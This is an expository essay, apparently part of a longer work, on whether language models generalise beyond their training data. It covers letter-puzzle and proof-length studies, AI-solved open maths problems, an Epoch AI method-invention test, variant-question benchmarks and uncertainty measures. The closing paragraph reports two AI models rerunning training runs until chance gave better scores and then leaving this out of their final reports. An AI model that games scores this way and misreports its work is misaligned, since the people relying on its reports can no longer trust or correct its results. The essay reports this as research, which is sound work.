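Zhao, Tan and colleagues (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025) trained small language models from scratch on letter-string puzzles so that they could control the training data completely. One operation, ROT13, replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other, a shift, moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle named two operations, and the model had to write the result of the first before giving the final answer. Such written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

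The models solved every puzzle that used pairs of operations from their training. When Zhao and colleagues left one of the four possible pairs out of training and tested the models on it, only 0.01% of the full solutions were correct. When the models had trained only on ROT13 and the test required shifts, no full solutions were correct. The table shows results for the intermediate step and the final answer separately.

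| Training pairs | Test pair | Intermediate step right | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All except shift twice | Shift twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| All except ROT13 twice | ROT13 twice | 100% | 0.01% |
| Both operations, in one order only | The same operations in the other order | 0% | 100% |

The design of the puzzles explains part of the failure. If the training data leave out "shift twice", every training puzzle that begins with a shift continues with ROT13. A model can fit these puzzles with the rule "after a shift, apply ROT13" and never use the second instruction. For APPLE, that rule gives PPLEA and then CCYRN, while the correct answer is PLEAP. The results are consistent with the model using such a rule, and Zhao and colleagues also report that the models followed the most similar pair from training. The training data did not determine the behaviour on the new input, as with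 the silent unit in the garden classifier.

The 100% in the last row is no more encouraging, because ROT13 and the shift give the same result in either order. A model that repeats the familiar order writes the wrong intermediate step but still reaches the right answer. Correct steps are not reliable evidence of a correct answer, or vice versa.

Models trained on strings of four letters also could not solve puzzles with three or five, and they added or dropped letters to make their solutions the usual length. But they quickly learned the operations missing from their training data after fine-tuning on data in which only about 0.015% of the examples used those operations.

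### From small models to large ones

Models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters all behaved similarly, as did two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned on the puzzles. Small size alone is therefore unlikely to explain the failure. The result does not show that large models fail on new combinations in general, because all these models learned the puzzles from very narrow data. With only four pairs of operations, a model can ignore the second instruction without making more errors in training, whereas with thousands of pairs it would be wrong most of the time.

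Fine-tuning on narrow data can also teach a model a false rule, as may have happened when researchers capped the rainfall in GraphCast's training data. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models may likewise have learned from the puzzles that a shift leads to ROT13, regardless of what they could do before fine-tuning.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" beyond the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that the loss on new inputs exceeds the training loss by at most $2B\Delta$, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. Here $B$ is the largest possible loss and $\Delta$ is the total variation distance between the distributions of training and new inputs. This upper bound does not imply that performance must fall, and once $\Delta$ reaches one half it allows any possible loss.

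Explanations of why large models succeed or fail can also be circular. Nobody can measure $\Delta$ for a model with undisclosed training data, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. If researchers then call every success in-distribution and every failure out-of-distribution, no result could count against the theory. To test it, they have to decide how unfamiliar an input is before seeing the model's answer.

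### Longer problems

Length is easier to measure than most kinds of novelty. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, built a dataset of more than 23 million logical statements, each with a proof that it is true or false. They fine-tuned some pretrained models to write a proof before answering and others to answer directly. The training statements had proofs up to the median length, and the test statements had longer ones.

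Writing a proof generally helped on broad sets of statements, which were varied but had fairly short proofs, but it hurt on narrow sets. The deepest narrow set used a version of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one), whose proofs can be exponentially long. On that set, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly was up to 50 percentage points more accurate than one that wrote proofs.

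The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often failed to reach an answer. The share of true statements also changed with proof length, so the longer test problems differed from the training problems in class frequency as well as length. Tong and colleagues caution that their models learned by copying proofs supplied in training, and that models which learn their own reasoning through rewards may behave differently.

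*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) trained a small transformer to follow chains of links and rewarded it only for correct final answers. The transformer then solved every test example, including those more complex than any in training, by following the chain one link at a time, which is the right general method for the task. This result depends on having the right training data.

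*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines theoretically which problems a transformer can learn to solve at lengths beyond its training examples. With a fixed vocabulary and the standard ways of encoding each token's position, a transformer that writes out its steps can still learn to solve only problems that a circuit with a fixed number of layers can solve. The main obstacles are copying text repeatedly and finding the last occurrence of an item. If the vocabulary can grow with the problem, so that the model can put unique markers in its text, the transformer can in principle imitate any computer program.

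A model can also avoid long inputs. In Sudoku experiments, *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) had the model reason in segments and carry summaries forward. The total reasoning grew by orders of magnitude between training and test, but the length of each segment stayed about the same. The paper calls this significantly easier than true length generalisation, which it says is still difficult to achieve reliably. Like the sine and cosine inputs for the periodic function, the segments replace an input far from the training data with inputs close to it.

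### Open problems in mathematics

In 2026, language models solved many mathematical problems that had been open for decades, which they should not have been able to do if they could only repeat patterns from narrow training data. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

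By 6 October, OpenAI had released papers on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 were fully solved and another 27% were solved in special cases. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many familiar objects.

The training data almost certainly contained no complete solution to the most famous problems, because mathematicians would have known of one, but it may have contained the ingredients. One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Previously, nobody had been able to exclude zeros from a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues note that the paper contains a new sieve, a type of counting method, but describes its contribution as making two existing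 methods compatible.

The mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his own techniques in the October papers. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he explains that he had several times replaced a smooth space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of long-run average behaviour. The model used this technique, and two papers that rely on it, to solve two problems that he considers as far apart as possible. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson refers to the "clever new ideas" in all 372 papers.

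### Can anyone test whether a proof is an extrapolation?

These descriptions are compatible, because whether a proof is new depends on the level at which one describes it. Every line of a formal proof follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules, so at that level every proof by a person or a machine combines familiar steps, even if the text as a whole is new. The disagreement is about the levels in between, where mathematicians speak of techniques and ideas but have no agreed list of them.

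Zhao and colleagues could separate new combinations from new operations because their puzzles had only two operations. The nearest equivalent for mathematics would be to remove every text that uses a chosen technique, retrain the model from scratch and see whether it reinvents the technique. Sun and colleagues ran a similar test by removing strong cyclones from the training data. A technique is much harder to remove because there is no simple measurement to filter by, as there is with air pressure for cyclones, and papers that lead up to the technique may contain most of the idea. Retraining a leading model would also be expensive.

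A less expensive test uses a model that finished training before the technique appeared. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports such a test by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model. It compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had trained on the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

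Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous count, but only 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have got there by copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

This may be a failure to extrapolate, but in a further experiment models also fell short when they already had the idea, so carrying out the research must have been part of the difficulty. Newer models had probably trained on the SDPO paper and appeared to remember its details, but they still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly reimplementing SDPO. Giving models the paper's text was not enough either. The test also covers only one method, so it is weak evidence of how often models could invent others.

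The contrast with mathematics is probably due partly to checking. A proof checker can confirm a correct proof with certainty, so a model can fail many times and still produce a sound result. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete computer-checkable version. Training experiments, however, give noisy scores, so a useless method can look good by chance. If so, the mathematical results are partly due to an exact component outside the network, which is consistent with Rocha and colleagues' argument about mixed systems. But a checker cannot supply the proof, so checking does not explain where the ideas come from.

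### Small changes to easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. It contains 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into 136 families of four. The questions in a family test the same skill but differ in details such as names, layout or the order of clauses. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when success required four correct answers to each of the four questions in a family.

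A score that requires sixteen correct answers in a row will be lower than single-answer accuracy even if the errors have nothing to do with unfamiliarity. If errors were independent, a model with 97.8% accuracy would have a 70% chance of getting all sixteen right. GPT-6.2 Astra had that accuracy but scored 92.4%, because most of its errors were repeated failures on the same few questions.

Among the best 12 models, 61–85% of the families with any error had errors on only one question, which does not suggest that models lack whole skills. But models from different companies often failed on the same question. In a family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on one question, giving 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions together produced 11 wrong answers.

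Unfamiliarity probably doesn't cause most of these errors. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one model had got wrong, and about 73% of the wrong answers came from misperceiving an image. The clearest sign of models relying on familiar training data is in 8% of the wrong answers, where the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the changed detail. This resembles the letter puzzles, in which models followed the most similar training example. People also make mistakes. A single person with pen and paper got 90.8% of the original questions right, even though Kelly and colleagues had dropped those that fewer than three of four people could solve.

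Language models can make errors just because a task is worded in a new way, yet they may handle a new theorem correctly. Ranking new wording as less novel than new combinations, and new combinations as less novel than new methods, therefore does not predict which tasks current models will fail.

### Many good answers or missing knowledge

A language model can spread probability over several next tokens just because the same answer can be worded in several ways. Asked for the capital of Australia, it could begin with "Canberra", "It" or "The", and all three can lead to the correct answer. Entropy over tokens or whole sentences includes this uncertainty about wording.

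Semantic entropy is meant to leave it out. One samples several answers to the same question, puts those with the same meaning into one group, and computes the entropy of the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c,$$

where $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. Suppose that ten samples consist of four of "Canberra", three of "It is Canberra" and three of "The capital is Canberra". The entropy over wordings is 1.57 bits, but the semantic entropy is zero. If five answers mean Canberra and five mean Sydney, the semantic entropy is 1 bit.

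Semantic entropy can be high even when a model has the knowledge to answer. Asked to "name a mammal", a model that can name thousands of mammals will give answers with many different meanings, all of them acceptable. Entropy can also be low when the model lacks the knowledge, because it may give the same wrong answer every time. On *Humanity's First Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra got about 2.2% of single tries wrong, and it would be expected to get all four of four tries wrong on about 2.1% of questions. Sampling again could reveal such errors only if the wrong answers differed from one another.

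The formula that splits entropy into aleatoric and epistemic parts treats all semantic entropy as aleatoric. The samples come from one set of weights, so there is no disagreement between models, and the epistemic part, the mutual information, is zero. Yet people use semantic entropy to look for missing knowledge, which is epistemic uncertainty.

A follow-up question can help distinguish the cases. In the mains-voltage example, the user's reply becomes part of the model's input, and if 120 and 230 volts were equally probable before, naming the country removes the full bit of uncertainty. But if the user has already named a country whose voltage the model has not learned, asking again will not help, and the model would have to look up the voltage. For "name a mammal", the model needs neither a follow-up question nor a lookup. The ICLR Blogposts essay cites a list of eleven sources of uncertainty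 in language, and suggests that such lists may be more useful in practice than the two traditional terms, because they help in choosing what to do next.

### Do models signal that an input is unfamiliar?

Ensembles of large language models take a lot of compute, so researchers look for ways to estimate uncertainty from a single model. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) tracked the uncertainty of five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, as the models wrote out their reasoning. They estimated epistemic uncertainty from how much a token's probability would change if the weights changed slightly. They also recorded two aleatoric measures, including the entropy of the next-token distribution. A simple classifier then used the level and slope of these measures to predict whether the final answer would be right.

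On grade-school math problems, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.81, depending on the model. In the best case, the first 300 tokens were enough to reach 0.80. Uncertainty fell more steeply during correct solutions than during incorrect ones. On small logic puzzles built from improbable words, the AUROC ranged from 0.80 for the largest model to 0.52, close to guessing, for the smallest. The epistemic measure predicted errors slightly less well than the aleatoric ones.

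These scores concern wrong answers, not unfamiliar inputs. Grünefeld and colleagues fitted and tested each classifier on problems with known answers from the same dataset, so the same signal may not work on a new kind of problem. A direct test would be to fit the classifier on one kind of problem and apply it to another.

Models' written statements about their own certainty are also an unreliable signal. Mohamadi and colleagues found in 2025 that leading models almost never abstained, even under heavy penalties for wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues found that models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives on 39% of the questions they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often the models hedged when they were right, so a higher rate may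 reflect a more cautious style rather than better awareness of errors.

In Epoch AI's experiment, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results, but their final reports left out that warning. Fable 5 described its reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol's report did not mention its reruns at all.
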